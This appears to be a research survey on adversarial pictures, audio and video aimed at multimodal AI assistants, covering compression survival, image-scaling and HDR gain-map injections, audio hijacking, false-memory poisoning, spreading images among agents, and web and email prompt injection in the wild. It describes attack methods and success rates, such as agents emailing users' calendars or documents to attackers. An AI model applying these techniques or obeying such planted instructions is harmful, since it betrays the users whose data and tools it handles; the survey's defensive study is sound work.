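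Success rates after compression can mislead without a figure for unaltered pictures. In *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* (2025), an older open model, InstructBLIP, gave harmful replies to 62.1% of the requests in a test set when it received a clean picture. One attack raised the rate to 77.9%, but after compression at quality 90 it was 60.8%, so compression had removed the whole effect. The paper's conclusion that compression makes this attack "nearly ineffective" is too strong for a second test set. There the rate was 56.3% with a clean picture, 73.7% with the attack and 66.7% after compression, so more than half of the effect remained.

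Deliberate compression is only a partial defense. In *PDA* (2026), it raised a model's accuracy under attack by 26 percentage points on one test, to 51%, and by 23 points on another, to 68%.

Compression is less effective against attacks that make larger changes to an image. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes an attack on robot-control models that exceeds the usual small limit on changes to each pixel. In simulation, the attack still succeeded 90% of the time on one model and 100% on the other after JPEG compression at quality 10, which visibly damages a picture. The rates for clean pictures were 23% and 14%, which suggests that any failure by the robot counted as a successful attack. Causing any failure is easier than making the robot do something in particular.

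### Real uploads

None of these tests sent the pictures through a real website. Liu, Zhou and colleagues did so in 2023, though they attacked image classifiers rather than assistants. With white-box access to the classifiers, they altered pictures to cause any wrong label, uploaded them to Facebook and the Chinese services QQ and WeChat, and tested the processed copies. The table shows success before and after uploading for a standard attack and for a version they designed to survive each platform.

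| Platform | Most a colour value could change | Standard attack | Attack designed to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1/255 | 98% → 45% | 99% → 93% |
| QQ | 2/255 | 100% → 8% | 100% → 60% |
| WeChat | 3/255 | 100% → 20% | 92% → 64% |

Facebook weakened the attacks least, even though the adversarial changes tested there were the smallest, so results from one platform don't reliably predict results on another. The samples were also small, with 200 pictures on Facebook, 100 on WeChat and 50 on QQ. Recent attacks on assistants typically allow changes of 8/255 or 16/255, and larger changes should survive uploading better. But causing any wrong label is easier than making an assistant see or do something specific, which is what most attackers want.

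A cruder attack that computes the whole perturbation in one step survived uploading better than the standard attack, which refines it over many steps. Under the same limits, its success fell from 98.5% to 81.5% on Facebook and from 100% to 46% on QQ. The standard attack's images apparently depended more on details that the platforms removed.

Ordinary processing is not a dependable defence, because attacks can be designed to survive it. But the researchers simulated each platform using pictures they had sent through it, so these attacks might weaken if a platform changed its processing.

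Checking files when users upload them could miss pictures that become effective only after the site processes them. An older attack designed to withstand JPEG compression fooled one classifier with 14.5% of its pictures before Facebook processed them and with 65% afterwards.

Like attackers, people who alter their own photographs to block face recognition need their changes to survive processing. According to *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of such methods, recompression and automatic face restoration erase simple pixel noise. Newer methods therefore place the changes where they are more likely to survive.

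#### Assistants on real platforms

The evidence for assistants is thinner. Zhang and colleagues write that their altered pictures "remain effective under common image degradations", and say, for example, that a screenshot of any picture in the paper is enough to mislead a reverse image search. They also tested the version of Grok that runs on X, where the pictures presumably went through the site's processing. However, they don't give success rates before and after processing, so their results show that some pictures survive but not how many.

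Written instructions in an image have survived at least one real upload. The picture that made OpenClaw overwrite its notes reached the agent through a public Discord channel, though Chen and colleagues showed this only once. Faint text is probably less durable than clearly visible text, because JPEG's rounding can erase letters that differ from the background by only a few brightness levels.

A better test would be to send adversarial pictures through social media and messaging apps, download them, and show the copies to current assistants. This would not be hard, since a similar method has already been used on other pictures. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026), a study of how to trace AI-generated pictures to the models that made them, tested pictures that had been sent through Facebook, Telegram and WeChat with the default settings and then downloaded. The WeChat test did not use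 the modes for sending files and original pictures, which suggests that the sender's choice of mode can affect how much a picture is damaged.

### Printed pictures and signs

People rarely print pictures from a social feed, but they do photograph packaging, posters and signs and ask assistants about them. For *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed altered pictures, photographed the prints with a phone and gave the photographs to an image classifier, which still misclassified many of them. As in the later Facebook tests, perturbations made in one step survived better than more refined ones.

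Athalye and colleagues made the effect much more durable in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018). They searched for changes that work on average across many simulated views, with the object turned, moved or lit differently, rather than in one exact view. They then 3D-printed a toy turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from most angles. Attacks meant to survive different screens or a website's processing use much the same idea.

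Those results concern image classifiers. An attacker who wants to mislead a multimodal assistant with a poster would probably find printed words more practical than a perturbation, because the camera only has to capture the words legibly. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano and colleagues showed that signs with written instructions could change the behaviour of a small robotic car that used a multimodal model to make decisions. That is weak evidence about printed perturbations, which must also survive the printer's limited colours, uneven lighting and the camera's compression.

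### When processing creates the danger

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), a report by the security company Trail of Bits, describes pictures that look harmless at full size but show a written instruction once software shrinks them. Each pixel in the smaller picture combines several pixels from the original, giving some more weight than others, so differences that a person overlooks in the large picture can form letters in the small one. Researchers already knew of similar attacks on older image-recognition systems, but an assistant can also act on the hidden instruction.

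In the main demonstration, a user gave such a picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. Gemini CLI showed no preview, so the user never saw the smaller version. The hidden instruction made the assistant email the user's calendar data to the attacker. This was possible because a connected service was set up to approve every action without asking the user. Trail of Bits also got the technique to work on Gemini's website, Google Assistant on an Android phone and several other products, but gives no success rates. One of these products, Vertex AI Studio, showed the user the full-size picture but gave the model the smaller one.

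This attack is less suited to a file posted for everyone. The researchers had to find out how each product shrank pictures and design the picture to match, so one file would work only on assistants that use a similar method. A website that resized the picture first would probably also break the effect. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or at least showing users exactly what the model receives. A later Black Hat Europe talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), extended the idea to other kinds of conversion, including audio.

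#### Two pictures in one file

Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels*, exploit a different mismatch, between what a screen displays and what a model reads. Many phones now take high-dynamic-range (HDR) photographs, which have a wider range of brightness than standard ones. The file holds a standard picture, which older screens can show, and a gain map, which tells newer screens how much to brighten or darken each pixel. AI systems often read only the standard picture. The researchers made files in which the gain map turns that picture into a completely different one, so a person with an HDR screen doesn't see what the model receives.

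Researchers tested the attack on five agents, including Codex and Claude Code, with 120 tasks each. The user asked the agent to send emails, schedule events or choose products using information in a picture, and the standard version of the picture contained altered details. The agents did what the attacker wanted in 95% to 100% of tasks. In one example, Codex sent a budget document to the attacker's address.

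The files also got past content checks. The team used 100 sexually explicit pictures that six commercial moderation services and nine leading models all detected when shown them directly. None detected anything in the disguised files, because the standard version of each file was harmless.

No model misinterpreted its input in these tests, so the attacker didn't need to know which model an agent used. A model with better vision would not help unless the software around it also read the gain map. One agent, DeepSeek Harness, resisted 82 of 120 attempts to make it publish explicit pictures, partly by inspecting the files' metadata. But it took nearly eight minutes per task, while the other agents took about one minute.

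HDR files also let an attacker avoid the usual trade-off between making changes durable and keeping them hidden. People don't see the file's standard version, so the attacker can alter it by any amount. In one white-box demonstration, an open model wrote the attacker's chosen sentence while the HDR version showed a harmless meme.

The effect disappears if a website discards the gain map, because people and models then receive the same picture. Instagram and Threads support HDR photographs, and one major social media platform, unnamed in the paper, confirmed the problem and rated it high severity. The user also needs an HDR screen. Ten people with such screens compared the disguised pictures with the originals and noticed nothing wrong, but the test was small. The agents received the files directly in controlled workspaces. An agent that works from screenshots would receive whichever version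 its screen displayed, so the results may not apply to browsing.

This attack may be easier to stop than computed perturbations, because the evidence is in the file. Shen and colleagues built a check that compares the two versions. It flagged all 600 disguised files in the main test and only one of 134 genuine phone photographs. Knowing how the check worked, they also tried to change individual characters of text without being flagged, and succeeded in one of 100 cases.

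## Do sound and video carry the same danger?

Sound can carry all three kinds of attack. A television advertisement set off voice assistants in people's homes years before anyone tested an agent with an altered picture. Video gives an attacker more routes because it combines pictures, speech and text, but researchers have measured video attacks much less.

### Advertisements that set off devices

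In April 2017 a man in a Burger King television advertisement said to the camera, "Okay Google, what is the Whopper burger?" "Okay Google" wakes Google's voice assistant, so the advertisement could trigger Google Home speakers near a television, as Kell (2017) reported in *Burger King's New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission*. The speakers took their answer from Wikipedia, so strangers could change what the advertisement made them say. Pranksters soon edited the entry to say that the burger contained "cyanide" and "toenails", according to IBTimes UK's *Google blocks Burger King's new ad from hijacking voice-activated Google Home devices*.

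Google stopped its devices from answering the question within three hours, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Burger King Spams Google Home With New TV Commercial* (2017). It could act that quickly because there was one known recording and Google ran the service behind every device.

Amazon has a more general method, called acoustic fingerprinting, which stops its Alexa devices from responding to known recordings. As VentureBeat explains, software divides a recording into a grid, with short stretches of time along one side and bands of pitch along the other. Each cell holds the logarithm of the sound energy at that time and pitch. The software then reduces each block of two by two cells to a single bit. Suppose one band has values of 9 and 6 at two successive moments, and the next band has 5 and 4. A typical calculation is

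(9 − 5) − (6 − 4) = 2

The result is positive, so the bit is 1. A quieter television lowers all four values by the same amount, so the result stays the same. The bits together make up the fingerprint, and two recordings match if few enough of their bits differ.

Amazon needs the finished file to fingerprint an advertisement before it airs. It asks advertisers to send the file at least 12 business days before a television broadcast and four before most other releases, according to its guide *Audio Fingerprinting*. Each device has a limited processor, so it stores only a few fingerprints, for advertisements likely to be on air, and Amazon's servers store the rest. If a device wakes and the servers find a match, they signal it to stop listening.

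The servers can also catch some broadcasts that Amazon did not know about. They compare each request with a fraction of the others arriving at about the same time. If at least two other customers' devices have sent the same audio, it probably came from a broadcast. Fortune (2018) reported Amazon's statement that this stops 80% to 90% of devices from responding.

Amazon's fingerprinting would work less well against a file posted online. People play a posted clip on different days, so matching requests may never arrive together, and without a match Amazon has no fingerprint to store. The method also assumes that the device should ignore the recording, so it can't help a user who asks an assistant to summarise a podcast, which the assistant has to process.

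### Commands hidden in music

Anyone in the room could hear the Burger King command, but *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that an attacker could hide one. Carlini and Wagner had white-box access to DeepSpeech, open software that turns speech into text. They chose ten false transcripts for each of 100 recordings, and by adding quiet sound to the recordings they made DeepSpeech produce every transcript exactly. The added sound was on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording, about a thirty-fifth of its amplitude. They could also make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech, or speech as silence.

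These attacks worked when the files were fed directly into the recogniser but failed when played through a loudspeaker. Carlini and Wagner made files that still worked after MP3 compression, but the added sound had to be about 15 decibels louder, or more than five times the amplitude.

In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid commands in songs and got them to work through the air. They played the songs 1.5 metres from a phone, recorded them on it and gave the recordings to Kaldi, another open recogniser. Success ranged from 60% to 96%, depending on the loudspeaker and the command, compared with 100% for files fed in directly. These figures are the share of words Kaldi recognised, so the share of whole commands it recognised correctly may have been lower.

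The added sound was also much stronger in the songs made for loudspeakers, at roughly 70% of the power of the song itself, compared with less than 4% in the songs made for direct input. None of the 204 people in a listening survey could make out a command in either kind. But 65% heard something abnormal in the loudspeaker versions, and many of them blamed the equipment.

Yuan and colleagues also tested the songs on iFLYTEK, a commercial Chinese speech recogniser they could not inspect. Two of the three commands worked every time, while the third scored 66% on one iFLYTEK service and 0% on another. None of the songs they tried worked on DeepSpeech. They also made a YouTube video containing a hidden "open the door" command, which iFLYTEK recognised from up to half a metre away. This was a single clip with a short command, but it suggests that a hidden command can still work after a hosting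 site has processed the video.

A year later, in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) hid the added sounds behind louder ones, so listeners effectively could not hear the change. They also made changes that still worked after simulated room echo.

### Models that process sound directly

A speech recogniser only converts speech to text, but many newer assistants pass sound through an audio encoder straight to the language model, much as they pass pictures through a vision encoder. An altered recording can therefore influence the whole reply. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed this with a few examples in 2023.

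In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an output-forcing attack called AudioHijack on 13 open models with white-box access. In their scenario, a user gives the assistant a stranger's recording along with a request the attacker can't predict. The researchers made each file using 100 requests and tested it on 100 others. The average success rate was between 79% and 96%, depending on the attacker's goal. On one older model, SpeechGPT, the attack succeeded only 15% to 42% of the time.

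Three of the models could use tools. The most elaborate goal was to make a model look up the user's calendar and email the entries to the attacker. This worked in 95%, 83% and 59% of trials. The third model often asked the user to confirm before sending the email, which suggests a simple confirmation step helps.

Most of the files were 15 seconds long, while podcasts and meetings are much longer. When the researchers altered 15 seconds of a one-minute recording, the attack worked 97% of the time. In a ten-minute recording, it worked 58% of the time, though altering 30 seconds raised the rate to 89%.

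#### Commercial services

The team then sent files that had worked on the open models to three commercial services, run by Microsoft and Mistral.

| Attacker's goal | Microsoft Phi-4 | Mistral Voxtral Mini | Mistral Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny that it can hear the recording | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuse the user's request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Give false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
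| Give the attacker's web link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopt a different identity | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuse a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

It is misleading to compare these rates with the far lower 0% that output-forcing pictures scored on leading commercial models, because the researchers had downloadable counterparts of the first two models and sent only files that had already succeeded on those counterparts. The results fit the earlier finding that a jailbreak picture can work on near-copies of the model it was made with.

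Voxtral Small has the same audio encoder as the model used to make the files but a different language model. In 2024, a shared encoder did not help jailbreak images transfer between models. It may have helped here because Mistral trained both models, or because some of these goals don't need exact wording. The web link has to be exact and had the lowest success rate, but a tool call also has to be exact and worked 41% of the time, so wording can't be the whole explanation.

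Chen, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that transfer between model families remains weak. They also tested no phones or smart speakers.

#### Instructions spoken over the user

A voice in a recording can tell an assistant what to do, as written instructions can. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) mixed spoken commands into recordings of users making ordinary requests, disguising the commands in ten ways. The attack did not require access to the model's weights. The 11 models tested followed the attacker's command in 49% of trials on average, and Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate, 69%. The tests used simulated tools, and another model judged the results.

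Success depended more on how the command was disguised than on which model was attacked. Whispered commands worked 6% of the time. Commands in a foreign language worked 72% of the time overall, with rates of 91% on Gemini 3 Pro and 83% on GPT-4o's audio version. Ultrasound, which people can't hear, worked best, at 82%. Physical ultrasound attacks usually need special equipment close to the device, so they are weak evidence about recordings posted online.

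The least affected model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, followed the attacker 27% of the time. But it carried out only 42% of users' requests correctly without an attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. A model that understands speech well can also understand an attacker's spoken instructions, just as a model that reads well can read instructions in a picture.

#### Sounds mistaken for other sounds

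Misperception attacks work on sound too. In *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio*, Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer (2026) exploited CLAP, a family of public encoders that many audio systems use to match sounds with descriptions. Their attack generates a new recording instead of slightly changing an old one. For example, it can produce a recording that still resembles a gunshot but that a model classifies as a hammer. Someone who posts their own recording has no original to preserve, so they may not be limited to small changes.

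One test used a related encoder that shared no weights with those used to make the sounds. When the system searched for recordings matching a description, the attacker's choice appeared in the top ten 52% of the time, compared with 6% for an ordinary small perturbation. All the systems were research models, and the researchers did not test speech recognition.

An attacker can also add a voice describing something that did not happen. *Audio Hallucination Attacks* (Seth, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reported success rates of 80% on Gemini 3 Pro and 95% on Audio Flamingo 3, an open model. But the tests also included misleading questions about absent sounds, so these headline rates do not show how much the added speech contributed.

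### Rooms, loudspeakers and compression

Audio attacks on current models can work when played aloud, but the results vary widely. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, made short noises that caused the open model Qwen2-Audio to write commands such as "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events". All the noises worked every time when fed directly to the model, though it had no user request to deal with. The researchers report that noises made to withstand playback and recording also worked through a loudspeaker.

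*AudioJailbreak* (2025) tested audio jailbreaks in a room with noise from an air conditioner, murmured conversation and traffic. From three metres away, the attack succeeded 30% to 70% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers did not try to hide the sound in this test. On one model, files made with simulated room echo worked much better than files made without it.

Torp and colleagues played their sounds outdoors, amid heavy noise, and recorded them with an iPhone. The model Audio Flamingo 2 misidentified the recordings as the attacker's chosen sound 18% to 19% of the time. Liu, Li and colleagues kept the loudspeaker half a metre from the device in their physical tests. Their average success rate fell from 69% with the loudspeaker directly in front of the device to 28% with it 90 degrees to the side.

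For a file that a user uploads, compression matters more than room echo, and as with pictures, an attack that survives one format may not survive another. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) tested jailbreak recordings made for 23 harmful requests. After compression with AAC, a common format for the sound in online videos, the recordings succeeded 65% and 70% of the time on two open models. They succeeded less often on the same models after MP3 compression. When the sound was reduced to 8,000 samples per second, about the quality of an old telephone line, they succeeded 13% to 44% of the time on three models.

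#### Defences

Liu, Li and colleagues built a defence that separates overlapping voices and blocks commands from a second speaker. It cut the success rate of foreign-language commands from 72% to 29%. But it wrongly flagged 35% of ordinary requests made over the noise of several people talking in a meeting.

Warning the model about attacks did little against most of AudioHijack's goals. A detector that measured how the model divided its attention between the recording and the user's words caught 93% of the altered files. When the attackers adjusted their files to avoid the detector, it caught 69%, and the attack's success rate fell by at most ten percentage points.

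### What a video model receives

A video can reach a model by three routes. The frames go through a vision encoder, the sound goes through an audio encoder or becomes a transcript, and any caption file goes in as text. Captions drawn into the frames also go through the vision encoder. An assistant that summarises a video from its transcript alone can't be misled by altered frames, but an instruction spoken in the video would still reach it.

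Models usually process only some of a video's frames. A ten-minute video at 30 frames per second has 18,000 frames, and a model that takes one per second receives 600. If an attacker alters a single frame, the model has about a one in 30 chance of receiving it. *CAVALRY-V* (2025), which describes attacks on video models including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0, notes that some models sample frames at regular intervals, while others select scene changes or frames they rate as important. An attack that alters only a few chosen frames may therefore work on one model but not another.

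Attackers can get around this by spreading changes across the video. *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs* (2025) reports that videos altered using an image model disrupted several open video models, with results close to those of white-box attacks.

Attacks designed for still images may not carry over easily to video. *VidDoS* (2026) tested attacks meant to waste computing time by making a model write very long answers. Existing image attacks barely changed the length of video models' answers, probably because these models combine information across frames, which smooths out changes that differ from one frame to the next. A patch that stayed in the same place throughout the video did work, even on driving videos from a collection not used to make it. This attack slows a system down but does not give the attacker control of it.

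Attackers can also target how a model chooses which frames to examine. *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (2025) describes an uploader who slightly alters a short harmful clip within a video so that an automated moderator's description omits the clip or gets it wrong. People watching the video would still see the clip. A similar omission could mislead someone who reads a summary instead of watching.

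These studies cover attacks that cause wrong, missing or overlong answers, so they are weak evidence that a video could make an assistant act against its user. There is also little evidence about the video-summarising tools that people use. The soundtrack may be the better-tested danger for now, because attacks on models that process audio have forced outputs and tool calls.

### Listeners and exposure

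People may find an altered sound harder to ignore than an altered picture, but they don't necessarily understand what is wrong. Liu, Li and colleagues tested their attacks on a commercial Doubao phone with 20 volunteers. When the commands were in a foreign language, in dialect or speeded up, people could notice a voice without understanding the command. AudioHijack disguises its changes as natural-sounding echo, and its makers call them imperceptible. But they measured this with software rather than human listeners, and they compared the altered files with versions that already had echo added, not with the original recordings.

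Assistants probably encounter strangers' audio less often than strangers' pictures. An agent that works from screenshots captures every picture on the screen, but it receives sound only if its software records or downloads the audio. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest several ways this could happen, such as uploaded recordings, online meetings and agents that fetch media from messages. None of these studies measures how often it happens. Timing is another obstacle for recordings that play aloud. Liu, Li and colleagues assumed an attacker who could play a command while the user was talking to the assistant, but someone who posts a video can't choose when it plays.

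Audio attacks seem to transfer between models in broadly the same way as picture attacks. Spoken instructions work on many models, but computed changes work best on models related to those used to make them. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) found that altered speech made with one version of Whisper, a widely used family of speech recognisers, also caused errors in smaller and larger versions. Most of the attacks it tested had little effect on recognisers of a different design. The CLAP results suggest that shared encoders could still expose many audio systems to the same file, but these audio studies include no transfer test comparable to the one in which altered pictures misled five recent commercial models.

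## Are such files a lasting danger on the open web today?

Some adversarial files could stay dangerous for years, but there appears to be no confirmed case of an attacker using a computed image against an AI assistant. Attackers already write instructions for AI systems, mostly as plain text in web pages and emails.

### How long a file stays dangerous

Deleting a file from the site where it first appeared may not end the danger. Other people may have reposted it, a website may still serve a cached copy, and a downloaded wallpaper stays on the user's computer. But a copy is harmless if no assistant in use reacts to it.

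A file made to attack an open model can keep working long after most users have switched to another, because some people run the model on their own computers and keep the same weights until they decide to replace them. A company that runs a commercial assistant can replace the model for everyone at once. It may also unintentionally stop some old files from working by changing how it resizes pictures.

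Adversarial files can work on models released after the files were made. The misperception pictures that fooled commercial models in 2026 were made using older public models, and pictures that steered purchases usually still worked on later versions of the same model. But the patch that made three Llama models write out a program failed on a closely related model. These results are only indirect evidence of how long such files keep working. No study appears to have tested adversarial files that were several years old on current assistants, although such a test would need little more than the old files.

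How easily a model can be attacked with new files is a separate question from whether old files still work on it. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that neither a larger language model nor a higher image resolution made open models harder to attack, but those attacks were made for the models being tested. A new model could be just as easy to attack as its predecessor and still be unaffected by files made to attack that predecessor.

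The best measurements of how long hostile material stays online concern text. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for instructions aimed at AI systems. They found such instructions on 9,676 pages and then looked for older copies of those pages. Of those that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an instruction.

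That figure makes the instructions look more durable than they are, because a scan on a single date is more likely to catch one that stays up for years than one that disappears within a week. The researchers also checked later whether the instructions in ordinary page elements were still there. By January 2026, about three months on, 34% of these had gone, some because a listing had closed. That is fairly quick, though most remained. The study did not cover pictures, which people copy and repost more readily than a web page's code.

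### False memories

A file can also have lasting effects after every copy has gone, if an agent has stored what it saw. Some agents now have a long-term memory that works roughly like this:

1. The user shares a picture, and the agent saves it with the conversation, often adding a caption that the model writes.
2. The user asks a question days or weeks later.
3. Software finds the stored entries most similar to the question and gives them to the model.
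4. The model answers as if those entries were a true record.

In *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque (2026) tested whether altered pictures could plant false memories in five AI memory systems, including one commercial product. They changed each colour value by at most 16/255, did not change the user's words, and had no access to the inner workings of the memory systems or the models.

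In the first set of tests, the altered picture replaced one from an earlier conversation, so that the agent would misremember something the user had described. In the second, the altered picture came with a new topic, so nothing in the agent's memory contradicted it. The researchers give the example of an assistant that remembers a meal as free of an allergen it contained. With GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 61.6% of the time in the first set and 58.4% in the second. When they tried the second kind of attack on five commercial models with one memory system, the success rate ranged from 48.8% on GPT-4o mini to 81.3% on GPT-4.1.

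The 61.6% figure overstates the damage. It counts answers that resembled the attacker's picture, but the number of correct answers fell by only about 17%, because the model could often rely on the surrounding conversation. When the researchers stored the attacker's target picture for comparison, the success rate equaled the retrieval rate on all five systems, so the measure seems to record mainly whether the planted picture was retrieved from memory. For new topics, the success rates on GPT-4o are all multiples of one sixteenth, so each is probably based on 16 questions.

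Someone who posts a file for strangers would also have a harder task than the researchers, who knew the later question and its correct answer when they chose the false content. The researchers also replaced pictures that the user was sharing, which in practice could require a compromised image host or malicious software on the user's device. They mention an agent that stores an altered picture from a web page, the most relevant route for posted files, but they did not test it.

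In tests with GPT-4o mini, blurring pictures before the model captioned them cut the attack's success rate from 35.9% to 15.6%, and JPEG compression cut it to 18.8%. Asking another model to check the captions made no difference, since a false caption reads as naturally as a true one. Pictures have to be filtered before the agent stores anything, because even a better model would presumably accept a false caption already in memory as true. It would presumably also accept the notes that OpenClaw overwrote after seeing a written instruction.

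### Agent Smith, a simulated epidemic

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), an early study of lasting effects, simulated up to a million agents built on the open model LLaVA-1.5. In each round, software paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair chose a picture from its album and asked a question about it, and the other answered and kept a copy of the picture. The researchers altered a picture so that agents would choose it and then write a particular harmful sentence word for word. In the largest simulation, nearly all the agents had done so after 27 to 31 rounds.

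They described the spread with the mathematics of infectious disease. Let c be the share of agents that have the picture, β the chance that an agent asking a question passes it on to a partner without it, and γ the chance that an agent loses it during a round. Then

c(next round) = c + βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The division by two is there because only half the agents ask questions in any round. At first, each carrier passes the picture to β/2 others per round and keeps it for about 1/γ rounds, so each carrier infects β/(2γ) agents. If β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, each carrier infects four agents, and the picture spreads until 75% of agents have it. If β is only 0.1, each carrier infects half an agent on average, and the picture dies out.

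The simulation made spreading easy. All the agents ran the same model, except in one test that split them between two, and the researchers had white-box access to the models when they made the picture. The agents talked to random partners, and every conversation included a picture. The million-agent simulation also began with the picture already in 1,024 agents' albums. The researchers' formula implies that starting with one agent would have taken about 14 more rounds in the ideal case.

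Giving agents a smaller memory slowed the spread but did not stop it. In a smaller simulation with a perturbation budget of 8/255, 85% of agents were writing the sentence by round 16 when their albums held ten pictures, and 44% when they held two.

The study is a useful warning to anyone who builds a network of agents that store and forward pictures automatically. It is weak evidence about the open web, where agents mostly work for separate users, run different models and have no reason to send pictures to random strangers. A popular post can also reach agents without spreading this way, because they visit it themselves.

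### What attackers actually do

The reported cases of pictures that hijack assistants come from researchers. *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG* (Sood, 2026) describes a harmless-looking picture that could make coding assistants expose sensitive data. According to SecurityWeek's *Attackers Could Exploit AI Vision Models Using Imperceptible Image Changes*, a Cisco team found that attackers could make pictures with instructions that an AI model follows but a person can't read. The computed audio attacks on speech recognisers and assistants were also experiments. The Burger King advertisement reached people's homes, but it used an ordinary voice.

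Attacks on older AI systems show a similar pattern. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed eight prominent, supposedly real-world attacks. Its categories included attacks that academics had carried out without malice, and attacks that someone would have good reason to try but that may never have happened outside research.

A team that included researchers at Meta and the security company Norton argued from such evidence that actual attackers use simple tactics (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, 2023). For example, 23 of the 100 adversarial phishing pages that NIST cites had blurred logos, according to *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024). Even there the makers' intent is uncertain, because researchers could only infer it from the finished pages.

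The lack of confirmed cases is not strong evidence that nobody has tried. According to Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, most AI security research still takes place in laboratories, and defenders have little insight into how attackers behave. An agent's mistake would also be hard to trace to a computed image. Someone whose agent bought the wrong guitar would probably assume the agent had chosen badly and never examine the product photograph.

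#### Instructions in web pages

Instructions in text are easier to find, and researchers have found thousands. Khodayari and colleagues identified pages with them at about eight in every million addresses they searched. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 instructions, 95% of which came from 54 templates. The table shows their main purposes. Some instructions had more than one, and another 2,632 had no clear purpose.

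| Purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, for example by making it write random numbers | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Most of the people who added these instructions were not attacking users. In the main crawl, site operators added 80.6% of them. Another 17.6% were in material such as job listings, and only 1.8% were in comments and other user posts.

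The instructions rarely worked. When Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages that contained them, small open models followed the instructions 4.2% of the time and closed models 0.6% of the time. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser never displays, such as code comments, so an agent that works only from screenshots would not encounter them.

In April 2026, Google reported similar results from its own scan, which found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and a few crude attempts to steal data or delete files. Malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no count, so the rise could be from a very small number. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents become more capable. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reported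 that the security company Forcepoint published further examples from live websites in the same week as Google's report.

Neither large scan analyzed the contents of images, and both covered little of social media. They could therefore have missed adversarial images even if there were many.

#### Instructions in emails

Criminals have also begun adding instructions for assistants to ordinary fraud. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the email security company Barracuda reported in October. Each email showed the recipient a password-protected attachment and its password, and also contained hidden text that could make an assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent when summarizing the inbox.

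Barracuda also described an invoice email containing hidden instructions for an assistant to add a false priority task, which was to change the account into which a company paid a supplier. If an employee did this, the money would go to the attacker. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino gives no figures for how often assistants followed the instructions.

These cases suggest why computed images might be rare. Hidden text takes almost no effort to write, requires no stand-in model and can be copied into thousands of messages. Attackers have little reason to compute a perturbation while hidden text still works. Better text filters could give them one, especially when the target is an agent that works from screenshots.

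### Glaze and Nightshade

Many artists already post pictures with computed perturbations, but to disrupt the training of image generators rather than to attack AI assistants. Glaze and Nightshade are free tools from the University of Chicago that artists apply to their own work before posting it. Glaze, released in 2023, makes slight changes so that an image generator trained on the picture learns the wrong style. Nightshade, released in 2024, makes the generator learn the wrong subject. A drawing of a dog might resemble a cat to a model in training, and enough such drawings could corrupt what the model learns about dogs.

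The technique resembles a misperception attack, but the artists are trying to stop companies from training on their work without permission, not to mislead people who ask an assistant about a drawing. A change designed to disrupt training may have no effect on how an assistant describes the drawing.

The two tools weaken one reason to doubt that computed attacks will become common, which is that making a perturbation takes expertise. Once someone has turned the method into an app, people with no technical knowledge can use it on every picture they post. The tools also mean that a perturbation alone doesn't show bad intent. The same is true of instructions in text, since over a quarter of those that Khodayari and colleagues found were there to protect personal information or copyright.

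### How much harm could one picture do?

A rough calculation shows how the number of victims depends on each condition. Suppose an image designed to make an AI assistant follow a command gets a million views.

| Step | Assumption | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Views | – | 1,000,000 |
| Views by agents | 1% | 10,000 |
| Agents on a vulnerable model | 20% | 2,000 |
| Attacks with a real effect | 20.3% | 406 |
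| Allowing for compression and resizing | One file in ten survives | About 41 |

The 20.3% is the average measured in the *AgentHijack* experiments, in which Liu and colleagues had the weights of every model they attacked and controlled exactly where the picture appeared. The other percentages are guesses, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

The final figure of 41 harmful runs is an average over many files. If a website processes every copy the same way, one file in ten would cause about 406 harmful runs and the other nine would cause none. An attacker could test files on the site first and post only one that still works after processing, in which case 406 is the better estimate.

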